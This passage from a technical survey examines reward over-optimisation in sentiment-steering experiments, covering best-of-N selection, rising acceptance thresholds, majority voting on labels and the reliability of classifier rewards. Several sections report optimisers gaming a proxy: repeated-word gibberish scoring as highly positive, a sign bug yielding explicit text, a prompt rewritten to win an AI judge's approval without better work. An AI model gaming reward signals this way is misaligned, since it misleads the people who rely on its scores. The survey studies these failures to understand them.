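Wahi uses the example to compare selection with weight training and prompting. The stand-in for weight training is a policy that can shift probability freely among the five outputs, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. With proxy A, its true reward rises to about 0.67 as the penalty weakens, then falls to 0.40. The stand-in for prompting can vary the distribution in only one way, and within limits. With proxy A, those limits stop it from concentrating entirely on e, so its true reward ends at 0.60. The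 limits don't help with proxy B, where its true reward ends at 0.04 and its proxy reward at 0.87.

Keeping the policy close to the reference model doesn't guarantee safety either. In another of Wahi's examples, a policy only 0.013 nats from the reference model has a proxy reward 0.40 above its true reward, while a policy 0.28 nats away has a proxy reward only 0.15 above. The gap is larger for the nearer policy because it moves towards the overrated output, while the other moves away from it. Wahi does prove that if the proxy's errors span a range of width M, the average error can grow by at most M · √(KL/2). At the 0.64 nats of best-of-4, this bound is 0.56M, which still allows a large increase in error.

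These stand-ins are too simple to rank real training, selection and prompting, but Wahi gives one example from a production system. An automatic change to a prompt raised an AI judge's approval rate for explanations from 23 to 80 per cent. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system was no more precise at finding defects.

### Film reviews that nobody should accept

Selection can produce more failures of a particular kind even when the average true reward rises with N. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) studies the case where every sample is bad and best-of-N returns the least bad one. An ordinary reward model can't detect that all the samples are bad, because preference pairs don't determine the zero point of its scores. Rho and Lee therefore let their simulated labellers reject both outputs.

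Gemma-3-270M, a small Google language model with 270 million parameters, was fine-tuned on 10,000 positive IMDb reviews. It then wrote two continuations for each of 12,000 openings from negative reviews. Each continuation's score is 2(p − 0.5), where p is the probability a sentiment classifier gave it of being positive. A continuation counts as acceptable if its score is above 0 and unacceptable if it is below 0.

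The labeller sees two continuations with scores r₁ and r₂ and a "reject both" option with a score of 0. The program adds random noise to all three and picks the highest, which gives

P(choose the first) = e^r₁ / (1 + e^r₁ + e^r₂).

The 1 in the denominator is e⁰, the weight of rejecting both. If the scores are 0.8 and −0.6, the labeller picks the first continuation 59 per cent of the time, picks the second 15 per cent, and rejects both 26 per cent. These labels are very noisy because the scores only run from −1 to 1. When both continuations score −1, the labeller rejects them only 58 per cent of the time.

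Rho and Lee trained a reward model on 10,000 of these choices, so a positive score predicts that a labeller would rather have the text than nothing. They ran best-of-N on openings from the IMDb test set and counted false acceptances, outputs that the reward model scores above 0 and the classifier scores below 0. The count rose from 104 at N = 1 to 210 at N = 32, although the mean classifier score also rose.

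Rho and Lee explain that on a hard prompt, more samples give the reward model more chances to make a mistake. Suppose that no continuation of a prompt is acceptable and the reward model wrongly accepts 2 per cent of them. The chance of at least one false acceptance is 2 per cent at N = 1 and 1 − 0.98³² = 48 per cent at N = 32. On easier prompts, a larger pool usually contains a good continuation that outscores the bad ones, so the mean can rise at the same time. The explanation is plausible, but Rho and Lee don't split the 104 and 210 cases by prompt difficulty.

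A rising count of false acceptances also doesn't mean that accepted outputs are less reliable. A larger pool is more likely to contain an output that the reward model accepts, so the number of correct acceptances grows too. At N = 32, 88.0 per cent of the accepted outputs were acceptable. Rho and Lee don't give this figure for N = 1, where there were 104 false acceptances. Precision there would also have been 88 per cent if the reward model had accepted about 870 outputs. If it had accepted fewer, precision would have been lower, and selecting from 32 samples would have raised it while doubling the number of false acceptances.

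The counts don't fit the stated size of the test. With 210 false acceptances and 88.0 per cent precision, the reward model must have accepted about 1,750 outputs, but Rho and Lee say they used 1,000 prompts. The results table lists 2,000 outcomes for every method. The percentages may still be right, for example if the test set had 2,000 prompts, but we can't read 210 as the number of failures in 1,000 prompts.

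#### A threshold that rises with N

Rho and Lee's remedy is to draw samples in batches and require a higher score when the pool is larger. The program draws 16 continuations and returns the best if it scores above 0.599. Otherwise it draws 16 more and returns the best of all 32 if it scores above 0.748. If that fails too, it can decline to answer.

The thresholds come from hard prompts. Rho and Lee sampled 150 continuations for each of 500 openings and used a statistical test to find openings where fewer than 5 per cent of continuations would score above 0. In effect, an opening counted as hard if at most 1 of its 150 continuations did. Let F(t) be the share of all continuations of hard prompts that score at or below t. The best of N samples stays at or below t with probability F(t)^N. The threshold t_N solves

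F(t_N)^N = F(0), so t_N is the score at quantile F(0)^(1/N).

If the result is below 0, the program uses 0 instead. The best of N samples from a hard prompt is then as likely to pass as a single sample is to score above 0.

Suppose 99.5 per cent of continuations of hard prompts score below 0. With a fixed threshold of 0, the best of 32 would pass 15 per cent of the time. The formula instead sets the threshold at quantile 0.995^(1/32), or 99.984 per cent, so the best of 32 passes only 0.5 per cent of the time. Only about 1 continuation in 6,400 scores that high, so estimating the threshold reliably requires a large collection of hard prompts. The reward model also determines which prompts count as hard. If it scores many bad continuations of an opening too highly, that opening doesn't count as hard and has no influence on the threshold.

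| Method, up to 32 samples | False acceptances | Correct acceptances | Acceptable outputs rejected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-32, threshold 0 | 210 | 1,539 | 74 | 88.0% |
| Two batches of 16, threshold 0 | 225 | 1,510 | 73 | 87.0% |
| Two batches of 16, rising threshold | 63 | 1,053 | 548 | 94.3% |

The rising threshold cut false acceptances by 70 per cent, and the mean classifier score fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. The mean does not reflect most of the harm, probably because it includes outputs that the rule would withhold. The rule rejected 884 of the 2,000 outputs, including 548 acceptable ones.

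The reduction comes from the stricter threshold. Stopping early with a threshold of 0 gave slightly more false acceptances than ordinary best-of-32, but cut the average running time from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds. Rho and Lee don't test best-of-32 with a threshold of 0.748, which might have avoided as many false acceptances without batches.

### What a sentiment reward produces when pushed too far

The worst outputs in sentiment experiments come from training, which can make a text common even if the reference model almost never writes it. Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy on their mock sentiment reward without a KL penalty. It gave quite different story openings the same continuation, which began "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Its outputs had mean log odds of about 8 of being positive, or a probability of 99.97 per cent. When they added a reward for varied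 output, the policy wrote different nonsense with an equally high score. Best-of-N would be very unlikely to find such a string even in thousands of ordinary GPT-2 samples.

A KL penalty keeps the text readable, but it doesn't ensure that the reward points in the right direction. In one of Ziegler and colleagues' runs with human labellers, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have led to gibberish, but the error also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the policy kept producing natural language while being optimised for the lowest ratings. Because the instructions told labellers to rate sexually explicit text very low, the policy soon produced only such text, even from innocent prompts. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. The failure came from a wrong objective rather than over-optimisation, and a check on fluency alone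 would have missed it.

Text can also be fluent and positive but useless. According to a second-hand account that has circulated online, OpenAI researchers once over-optimised a GPT model for positive sentiment, and it steered every story to a wedding party. The transitions usually made sense, but at least once the model ended the story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding. One suggested explanation is that the sentiment model gave weddings more confident positive scores than other happy events, so a wedding got the highest reward whatever the opening. The account includes no measurements. If it is accurate, the sentiment model correctly scored weddings as happy, and the stories were poor because the score didn't measure qualities such as variety and relevance to the story.

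Selection could drift the same way, but more slowly. If 1 in 1,000 of the reference model's continuations turned to a wedding and those always scored highest, best-of-16 would return a wedding 1.6 per cent of the time and best-of-1,000 63 per cent of the time.

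## What changes when the model's output is only a label?

In sentiment labelling, an experimenter can still draw several answers and select one, as best-of-N does with free text, but the only possible answers are "positive" and "negative". Drawing more samples gives a more precise estimate of how often the model gives each label, but it can't produce a better output.

The usual selection rule is majority voting. When the model writes out its reasoning before each label, researchers call the procedure self-consistency.

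### Five votes on one review

Suppose a model has a 60 per cent chance of labelling a particular review correctly, and we draw five independent answers. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are right:

10 · 0.6³ · 0.4² + 5 · 0.6⁴ · 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683.

If a model has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the correct one of two labels, taking a majority vote over five independent samples raises that chance to 68.3 per cent. If the model has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority is wrong 68.3 per cent of the time, so voting lowers the chance of a correct label to 31.7 per cent.

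| Chance that one answer is right | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.1% | almost 100% |
| 60% | 68.3% | 84.6% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 40% | 31.7% | 15.4% |
| 10% | 0.9% | almost 0% |

As the number of votes grows, the majority settles on whichever label the model is more likely to give, right or wrong. Voting can do better when there are many possible answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model that is right 30 per cent of the time, yet the right answer still wins the vote because the wrong answers are scattered. For example, if seven wrong answers each came up 10 per cent of the time, the right one would be the most frequent. In sentiment labelling with two labels, every wrong answer is the same, so taking the majority of five votes would reduce accuracy from 30 per cent to 16.3 per cent.

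A model's average accuracy therefore doesn't tell us whether voting will help. It depends on how the mistakes are spread over the reviews.

| Chance of a correct answer | Accuracy of one answer | Accuracy of five votes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% on every review | 80% | 94.2% |
| 100% on four-fifths of the reviews, 0% on the rest | 80% | 80% |
| 100% on 70% of the reviews, 40% on the rest | 82% | 79.5% |

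In all three rows, the five answers to any one review are independent draws. In the last two rows, their errors are still correlated across the dataset, because a wrong first answer is a sign that the review is difficult and that the second answer is likely to be wrong too.

Different models can share errors too. *TriAgent* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Financial PhraseBank, a collection of financial news sentences that annotators marked as positive, neutral or negative. The sentence reports that a company's net profit halved. VADER, which scores words from a list, and FinBERT, a small network for financial text, both label it positive, apparently because of the word "profit". The language model Qwen-7B correctly labels it negative, but a majority vote of the three would be wrong.

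Voting can raise the expected error rate only by a limited amount when the answers come from one model and one prompt. If each answer to an item is wrong with probability e, the majority of three is wrong with probability 3e² − 2e³, which is e multiplied by e(3 − 2e). That factor peaks at 1.125, when e = 0.75, so three votes can raise a dataset's expected error rate by at most an eighth, for instance from 8 to 9 per cent. With two labels and any odd number of votes, the expected error rate can at most double.

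If the model answers with only a label, there is usually no need to sample several answers and take a vote. The experimenter can read the probabilities of the two label words from a single call and choose the more probable one, which is the label that would win a vote over infinitely many samples. When the model reasons first, a label's probability is spread over all the lines of reasoning that could lead to it, so sampling is the practical way to estimate it.

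### What voting has added in practice

Repeated sampling helped in a test with five labels. Niimi (2025), in *A Simple Ensemble Strategy for LLM Inference*, had Llama-3-8B predict the star ratings of 1,000 Yelp restaurant reviews. Taking the median of five samples raised accuracy from 74.9 to 77.8 per cent. A single answer from the 70-billion-parameter version was 77.9 per cent accurate but took more than twice as long. Niimi chose the median over a majority vote because stars have an order and a vote can tie. With two labels and five valid answers, the two methods give the same result.

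Niimi also reports that the root-mean-square error fell from 0.562 to 0.424 stars, but it can't be below 0.471 if 22.2 per cent of the ratings are wrong by at least one whole star. The discrepancy may arise because some medians fell on half-stars, which can happen when the program discards an invalid answer and takes the median of the remaining four.

The results on two labels are less encouraging. *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (Schmitt, Schwerk and Lempert, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which were current in January 2025, on 1,000 sentences from SST-2. It measured F1, a score that penalises both missed and false uses of a label and is close to accuracy here. The table gives 95 per cent intervals for the change in F1 from a plain prompt, in points out of 100.

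| Method | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| One answer with reasoning | −2.0 to +1.3 | +4.0 to +8.0 |
| Majority of three answers with reasoning | −10.5 to −6.0 | +2.8 to +7.0 |

Voting added nothing to Gemini's score with one reasoned answer. Schmitt and colleagues attribute GPT-4o mini's loss to confident mistakes that the majority repeats, but voting alone can't cause so large a loss. The plain prompt scored 91, and one reasoned answer scored at worst 2 points lower, an error rate of about 11 per cent. Three votes could raise that to at most 12.4 per cent, which is 3.4 points worse than the plain prompt, while the smallest loss in the reported interval is 6 points. Something else probably differed between the runs. The intervals also don't always match the scores. Gemini scored 95 with one reasoned answer, 10 points above its plain prompt, but the interval for that gain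 ends at 8.

Giving the voters different roles didn't help in finance. Xu and colleagues told Qwen2.5-1.5B to label sentences as a market optimist, a pessimist and a neutral observer. Their majority vote had an F1 of 0.66, against 0.69 for the model without roles. The three roles agreed 81 per cent of the time, so the votes were far from independent.

The same small model scored 0.87 when it was given the labels from VADER and FinBERT before producing its own. Xu and colleagues credit the variety of the three programs, but FinBERT's training data may have included the answers. Vamvourellis and Mehta (2025), in *Reasoning or Overthinking*, note that what appears to be the same version of FinBERT was trained on 3,101 sentences from Financial PhraseBank. *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the same warning about two other specialised models with high scores on this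 dataset.

Evidence from other tasks is mixed on whether voting helps. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), language models graded texts, and the majority of three runs agreed with human judgments more often than a single run did on average. For DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3, the majority even beat the best single run. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) found that repeated calls to GPT and Gemini models agreed so closely that voting could correct little. Their agreement scores ranged from 0.886 to 0.969, where 1 is perfect agreement.

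Varying the wording of the prompt creates more disagreement. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) reports that a vote over ten wordings made labels much more stable, but warns that a stable label can still be wrong if the model has the same bias under every wording. Ideally, an experimenter would vote only on items the model usually gets right, but these are hard to identify without the answers. For difficult science questions, *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tried two signals that take little compute, and neither agreement among a few samples nor the model's uncertainty about each token worked.

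### "At least one answer is right"

Researchers often report coverage, the share of items for which at least one of N samples is right. For mathematics problems, this shows whether the model can find the solution at all. With two labels it shows almost nothing, because a program that flips a coin for every answer has a coverage of

1 − 0.5⁵ = 96.9 per cent at N = 5,

and 99.9 per cent at N = 10. A model that always gives the same label to the same review and is right on 90 per cent of reviews has a coverage of 90 per cent at every N. It is a far better labeller than the coin, but it has lower coverage.

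Guessing achieves less coverage when there are more possible answers. With five samples, a random guesser reaches 67.2 per cent coverage if the answer is one of five star ratings, and 0.5 per cent if it is one of a thousand numbers. For sentiment labels, an experimenter would have to compare the model's coverage with that of a guesser who gives each label as often as the model does for the result to be informative.

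### A preference pair made from a label

A labelled review easily becomes a preference pair, with the correct word as the chosen answer and the other word as the rejected one. Let d be the reward for answering "positive" minus the reward for answering "negative". The Bradley-Terry loss is then

−ln sigmoid(d) for a positive review, and −ln sigmoid(−d) for a negative one.

This is the same loss used to train an ordinary two-class classifier, where d is the log odds that the review is positive. The reward model is therefore a sentiment classifier, and the pairs contain no more information than the labels.

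DPO also trains a classifier in this setting, but it can make the policy extremely confident. Its implied reward difference d is β times the change in the policy's log odds. If the reference model gives both labels equal probability and β = 0.1, the policy needs log odds of 20 to reach d = 2, which leaves a probability of about two in a billion for the other label. Repeated sampling from such a policy would almost always give the same label.

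Reranking with a reward model also works differently on labels. The reward model picks its preferred label whenever that label appears among the samples. Suppose the language model is right 60 per cent of the time on every review, and the reward model prefers the right label on 80 per cent of reviews. On those reviews, best-of-5 fails only if all five answers are wrong, so it succeeds 99.0 per cent of the time. On the others, it succeeds only if all five are right, which happens 7.8 per cent of the time. The overall accuracy is

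0.8 × 0.990 + 0.2 × 0.078 = 80.7 per cent,

almost the same as the reward model's own accuracy. The experimenter could save the five samples and let the reward model score the two words directly.

Reranking could be more useful when the model reasons first, because the reward model can then score the reasoning as well as the label. There is little evidence for this in sentiment labelling, and the closest results come from other tasks. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a reward on expert reasoning and uses it to choose among 16 samples. This beat a random choice from the same samples in 26 of 27 settings. Reranking did best with few samples, majority voting improved as the number of samples grew, and a vote weighted by the rewards did best overall.

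The same order may not hold for sentiment. According to the theory in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), mild reranking helps when higher-reward outputs tend to have lower error. When the only outputs are two labels, that condition holds or fails completely for each review. A weighted vote could help only if the reward model scores good reasoning above bad among answers that reach different labels.

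### A right label after bad reasoning

A correct label is weak evidence that the reasoning before it was sound. Suppose a model reasons soundly 60 per cent of the time and, when it does, always gives the right label. When its reasoning is faulty, its label is right half the time by chance. It then gives the right label 60 + 20 = 80 per cent of the time, and a quarter of those right labels follow faulty reasoning. If the answer were a number that faulty reasoning gets right only 1 per cent of the time, fewer than 1 in 100 right answers would follow faulty reasoning.

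A reward based on the label can't distinguish these cases. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) defines correct reasoning and a correct answer separately, and its reward depends only on the answer. The analysis uses GRPO, subtracting the group's average reward from each answer's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation. In the example, every right label scores +0.5 and every wrong one −2, whatever the reasoning.

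Training on this score still favours sound reasoning on average, because sound reasoning always scores +0.5 while faulty reasoning averages −0.75. That difference is 1.25, whereas with the numerical answer it would be 2.0. Preference pairs have the same weakness if the experimenter chooses a reasoned answer that ends in the right label over one that ends in the wrong label, since about a quarter of the chosen texts would contain faulty reasoning.

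Scoring only the label can also penalise good reasoning. Vamvourellis and Mehta describe headlines about small increases in sales, such as 1 per cent, which annotators generally marked as positive. Some models reasoned that such a small rise might not matter, especially if it didn't come from the company's existing business, and answered "neutral" or "negative". Vamvourellis and Mehta consider this reasoning economically sound, but the answers count as mistakes.

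### Does reasoning first improve the label?

Reasoning mostly made financial sentiment labels worse. Vamvourellis and Mehta tested three OpenAI models on the 4,845 sentences of Financial PhraseBank, with no examples in the prompt. Each of the following scores is an average of the F1 for the three labels, on the sentences where all annotators agreed.

| Model | Label only | Short reasoning, then label | Long reasoning, then label | Label, then explanation |
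|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.895 | 0.841 | 0.866 | 0.865 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.890 | 0.776 | 0.799 | 0.830 |
| o3-mini | 0.797 | 0.776 | 0.784 | 0.825 |

o3-mini reasons internally even when the prompt asks only for a label, so its first column doesn't measure its performance without reasoning. The gap between answering directly and reasoning first was generally smaller on sentences the annotators disagreed on. Longer reasoning went with lower scores, but this doesn't show that length causes mistakes, because harder sentences may lead to longer reasoning.

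Most of the loss comes from the neutral label. Neutral sentences that GPT-4.1 mislabelled as positive made up 14.4 per cent of the dataset without reasoning and 21.1 per cent with short reasoning. GPT-4.1 confused positive with negative in only 0.4 per cent of sentences without reasoning and 1.3 per cent with it, and GPT-4o did so in 0.2 per cent either way. Annotators also found it harder to separate positive from neutral, agreeing 75.2 per cent of the time, compared with 98.7 per cent for positive and negative. A two-label task without neutral texts would avoid most of these errors, so the financial results are a poor guide to labelling film reviews.

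Huang and Wang (2026) found in *Task Complexity Matters* that on IMDb, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had an F1 of 78.0 without examples in the prompt, while DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from, had 97.9. With examples, both reached 99.3. R1 could evidently label the reviews, so its low score without examples may reflect trouble with the instructions or the answer format.

Models whose reasoning can be switched on and off allow a cleaner comparison. Huang and Wang tested seven from the Qwen3, Granite 3.3 and Magistral families, all released in 2025. Reasoning raised the F1 score by an average of 0.5 points without examples and lowered it by 0.3 points with the best number of examples. The change for individual models ranged from −2.2 to +2.1 points. Most scores were already between 95 and 99, which left little room for improvement. Running the models with reasoning usually took several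 times as long.

Reasoning was more useful when there were more labels to tell apart. In a test with 27 emotions, it improved results in 12 of 14 comparisons, by up to 16 points. On film reviews, Huang and Wang saw models dwell on small faults, such as a weak subplot, and occasionally change a correct "positive" to "negative" as a result.

*Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) found a similar pattern on SST. An OpenAI model labelled 92 of 100 sentences correctly when it gave only the label, 88 when it explained the label afterwards, and 85 when it explained first, though these differences amount to only a few sentences. *FinSentLLM* (2025) found GPT-5 slightly weaker than GPT-4o mini on financial sentiment, so newer general models aren't always better at short texts.

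### The order and names of the labels

A model may be biased toward an answer because of its position or name. Suppose a review gives the right label log odds of 0.5, but a bias toward option B adds 1 to the log odds of B. The model then picks the right label 38 per cent of the time when it is option A (log odds of −0.5) and 82 per cent of the time when it is option B (log odds of 1.5).

Voting can't correct a preference for option B while the options stay in the same order. With the right label as option A, five votes lower the chance of a correct answer from 38 to 28 per cent. Asking the question in both orders and averaging the log odds cancels the preference and restores the original log odds of 0.5, or a 62 per cent chance of a correct answer. In an online discussion of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that labelled film reviews, one commenter suggested that multiple-choice tests in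 the training data had made it favour option B, but nobody in the discussion had tested that explanation.

Replacing A and B with P and N would avoid a bias toward the letter B, but the model may then be biased toward one of the new letters or toward the option that comes first. An experimenter can check for both biases by swapping the letters and the order of the options separately.

Schmitt and colleagues' results show how strongly a model can favour one label. With the plain prompt, Gemini 1.5 Flash correctly labelled 99 per cent of the negative SST-2 sentences but only 72 per cent of the positive ones. Adding one positive example to the prompt raised accuracy on the positive sentences to 81 per cent, and using two examples of each label raised it to 84 per cent. Accuracy on the negative sentences stayed at 99 per cent. On German tweets with three labels, one neutral example raised the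 share of neutral tweets that Gemini labelled correctly from 37 to 51 per cent, but lowered the shares for positive and negative tweets.

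## How far can the sentiment classifier be trusted as the truth?

Labelling experiments grade a model against a dataset's labels, while generation experiments grade it with a classifier trained on such labels. A high classifier score is good evidence that a generated review is positive only if the labels were right, the classifier learned to predict them, and it still works on text optimised for a high score.

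Experiments that only compare how well algorithms maximise a given score don't depend on whether the classifier judges sentiment correctly. Its errors matter once the experimenter claims that an algorithm produced more positive reviews.

### Wrong labels and missing ones

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten popular test sets. They used trained models to flag items whose labels seemed improbable, then had five crowd workers check each flagged item. They counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

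Models flagged 1,310 of IMDb's 25,000 test reviews as possible label errors. Workers checked these and did not confirm the original label for 725, or 2.9 per cent of the test set. They agreed on the opposite label for 173 and reached no agreement on the other 552, which are better described as ambiguous than as mislabelled. Both counts are minimums, because nobody checked the reviews that the models didn't flag.

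For Amazon reviews, the estimated label error rate was 3.9 per cent, based on a check of 1,000 of the roughly 533,000 flagged reviews. The labels were one, three or five stars, so some of the errors involve lukewarm reviews, and the rate isn't directly comparable with IMDb's.

These errors limit what we can conclude from a labelling score. A perfect reader would score about 99.3 per cent on IMDb if every ambiguous label happened to match its answer, and 97.1 per cent if none did. The two DeepSeek models that Huang and Wang tested reached an F1 of 99.3 with examples in the prompt. Near that level, a gain of half a point may only mean that a model is better at guessing ambiguous labels, or that its training data included the reviews.

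The lack of neutral examples probably does more harm in generation experiments. SST-2 leaves out neutral sentences, IMDb leaves out middling reviews, and Amazon Polarity, a two-class collection of Amazon reviews, leaves out those with three stars. A classifier's accuracy on these datasets is therefore its accuracy on the easier cases. Suppose it correctly labels 97 per cent of clearly positive or negative texts but only 50 per cent of lukewarm ones, the same as guessing. If a fifth of a language model's continuations are lukewarm, the classifier's overall accuracy on them is 0.8 × 97 + 0.2 × 50 = 87.6 per cent.

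### Reviews edited to reverse their sentiment

A classifier can also predict the labels well for the wrong reasons. If most horror films in the training data got bad reviews, the word "horror" helps predict a negative label, although it expresses no opinion.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) tested for such shortcuts in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They asked crowd workers to change IMDb reviews just enough to reverse the sentiment while keeping the text coherent. "A gripping horror film" might become "a tedious horror film". The correct label changes but the genre doesn't, so a classifier that relies on genre will tend to get one version wrong.

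The classifiers in the table learned only from original reviews. The support vector machine weighs individual words, the Bi-LSTM is a small network that reads the text in both directions, and BERT is a larger network that Google had already trained on general text.

| Classifier | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 80.0% | 51.0% |
| Bi-LSTM | 79.3% | 55.7% |
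| BERT | 87.4% | 82.2% |

The support vector machine did no better than guessing on the edited reviews, while BERT's accuracy was only about five points lower than on the originals. The classifiers were trained on just 1,707 reviews, which is one reason their accuracy on the originals is modest. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT on the originals and the edits together, its accuracy rose to 88.5 per cent on the originals and 95.1 per cent on the edits.

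The drop in accuracy on edited reviews overstates how often shortcuts fail on ordinary reviews. Editing turns negative horror reviews into positive ones, so a classifier that treats horror as a sign of a negative review tends to get the edited versions wrong. A Bi-LSTM trained only on edited reviews did worse on the originals, with 62.5 per cent accuracy compared with 89.1 per cent on edited reviews.

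More training data doesn't remove the weakness. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Artzi and colleagues (2020) had experts edit IMDb reviews. A BERT classifier's accuracy fell from 93.8 per cent on the original reviews to 84.2 per cent on the edited ones, and it labelled both versions correctly in only 77.8 per cent of cases. Newer language models label ordinary reviews more accurately than BERT, but they need the same test because a high score on ordinary reviews can't rule out shortcuts.

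A classifier's shortcuts matter more when it is used to reward generated text than when it labels reviews. Suppose the word "romantic" adds 0.5 to a review's log odds regardless of the reviewer's opinion of the film. This changes the label only for reviews near the decision boundary. But if the log odds are the reward, the optimal policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β multiplies the relative probability of every continuation containing the word by e^(0.5/β), which is 1.6 at β = 1 and 148 at β = 0.1. The policy then writes about romance more often because the classifier was trained on reviews that favoured romantic films.

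### From whole reviews to fragments

The classifier learns from complete reviews, often a couple of hundred words long, but then scores fragments of at most 24 tokens in the Hugging Face tutorial and 120 in Bobbili and colleagues' experiment. A fragment may end before the verdict that a complete review usually contains, or even in the middle of a word.

An example from Bobbili and colleagues shows that a positive continuation can still be a poor one. The prompt complains that Paul Mazursky "misfires on this film" and says the acting, among other things, is off the mark. Their method, PITA, continues with "This is not a great film", then calls the acting excellent. This makes the review more positive, as intended, but it also makes the review contradict itself, and a sentiment score doesn't measure consistency.

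The mix of texts changes too. IMDb's test set is half positive, and a classifier that is right about 93 per cent of both classes will also be right about 93 per cent of the texts it calls positive. Now suppose that only 5 per cent of the continuations of a hostile opening are positive. The share of accepted texts that really are positive becomes

(0.05 × 0.93) / (0.05 × 0.93 + 0.95 × 0.07) = 41 per cent.

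The classifier is exactly as accurate as before, but most of the texts it accepts are negative. Its test accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well it works on the prompts where steering is most needed.

Optimised text is even further from the training data. Ziegler and colleagues' classifier gave a near-perfect score to a string of repeated "easily". Nobody could have predicted this from its accuracy on human reviews, because people don't write such reviews.

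### Probability or log odds

A log-odds reward keeps rising as an almost certainly positive text becomes more positive, while a probability reward barely rises. The table shows how much this difference affects the optimal policy for three texts that the reference model is equally likely to write. β is 1 for log odds and 0.153 for probability, so that both rewards suppress the negative text equally.

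| Text | Probability of being positive | Log odds | Relative weight, log odds as reward | Relative weight, probability as reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative review | 0.05 | −2.94 | 1/361 | 1/361 |
| Good review | 0.95 | 2.94 | 1 | 1 |
| Gushing review | 0.9999 | 9.21 | 526 | 1.4 |

The policy writes the gushing review, scored 0.9999, about as often as the good one, scored 0.95, when the reward is probability, but 526 times as often when the reward is log odds. That preference depends on the difference between the two scores, and the labels offer the least support at the top of that range. If at least 0.7 per cent of IMDb's labels are wrong, a test on IMDb can hardly establish that a text deserves 0.9999 rather than 0.99.

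Log odds have the advantage that they still separate texts when nearly everything the policy writes is positive. But an experimenter who only wants positive reviews has little use for that separation, and a reward based on log odds favours whatever makes the classifier most confident, including its shortcuts.

Some experiments use neither scale. Bobbili and colleagues use the raw score for the positive class. In a two-class network, the log odds are that score minus the score for the negative class. The two scores are often nearly equal and opposite, so the log odds are roughly twice the raw score. An average raw score is hard to interpret. If every review scored either +2.5 or −2.5, Q#'s rise in average score from −0.52 to 0.22 with the true reward would mean that the share of positive reviews rose from 40 to 54 per cent.

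### The classifiers that serve as truth

Experimenters have used quite different networks as the ground truth, including DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, and RoBERTa, a later version of BERT with more training.

| Classifier | Network | Labelled training data | Possible labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| lvwerra/distilbert-imdb | DistilBERT | IMDb reviews | Positive, negative |
| siebert/sentiment-roberta-large-english | RoBERTa, large | 15 datasets, including reviews and tweets | Positive, negative |
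| cardiffnlp/twitter-roberta-base-sentiment-latest | RoBERTa, base size | Tweets | Positive, neutral, negative |

Rafailov and colleagues chose the second, known as SiEBERT, because they found the rewards from the "default" model "somewhat inaccurate". They don't name the default or say how inaccurate it was. The default was probably the IMDb DistilBERT, the classifier in the tutorial for the library they used for one of their PPO runs.

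Ahmed and colleagues use a DistilBERT classifier from the same developer and expect it to be reliable because it was trained on IMDb data. Its documentation gives an accuracy of 92.8 per cent. The IMDb training is a good reason to trust the classifier on whole IMDb reviews, but a weaker reason to trust it on continuations of a few words, where Rafailov and colleagues were dissatisfied with their default classifier.

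SiEBERT's broader training should help with unfamiliar text. According to its documentation, it averages 93.2 per cent accuracy on held-out parts of its 15 datasets, compared with 78.1 per cent for a DistilBERT trained only on SST-2. The comparison favours SiEBERT because it was trained on other examples from all 15 sources. When its developers tested it on datasets left out of training, accuracy fell by only about 3 points on average.

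The Cardiff model has a third label, "neutral", but Rho and Lee's reward, 2(p − 0.5), depends only on the probability of "positive". Suppose the model gives a lukewarm review probabilities of 0.40 for positive, 0.55 for neutral and 0.05 for negative. The reward is −0.2, so the review counts as unacceptable, although "positive" is eight times as probable as "negative". If we drop the neutral label and rescale, the probability of "positive" is 0.89 and the reward is 0.78. Some of the false acceptances that Rho and Lee count may therefore be neutral reviews, not negative ones.

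Even two good classifiers can disagree noticeably. If one labels 93 per cent of a set of reviews correctly and the other labels 96 per cent correctly, they disagree on between 3 and 11 per cent of the reviews. These limits don't apply to optimised text, because accuracy on human reviews doesn't constrain how the classifiers score anything else. Rescoring saved outputs with a second classifier takes very little compute and shows whether the ranking of methods changes.

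### One classifier for both roles

In most sentiment testbeds, the classifier that grades the outputs also supplied the training signal, either directly or through preference labels.

| Experiment | Source of the signal | Classifier that grades |
|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, PPO with true reward | SiEBERT's score | SiEBERT |
| Rafailov and colleagues, DPO | Pairs labelled by SiEBERT | SiEBERT |
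| Bobbili and colleagues, Q# | IMDb DistilBERT's score | IMDb DistilBERT |
| Bobbili and colleagues, PITA | Pairs labelled by the IMDb DistilBERT | IMDb DistilBERT |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Score and gradient of a DistilBERT classifier | The same classifier |
| Rho and Lee | Reward model fitted to choices simulated with the Cardiff model | Cardiff model |
| Deng and Raffel | Reward model trained on labelled human reviews | DistilBERT trained on SST-2 |

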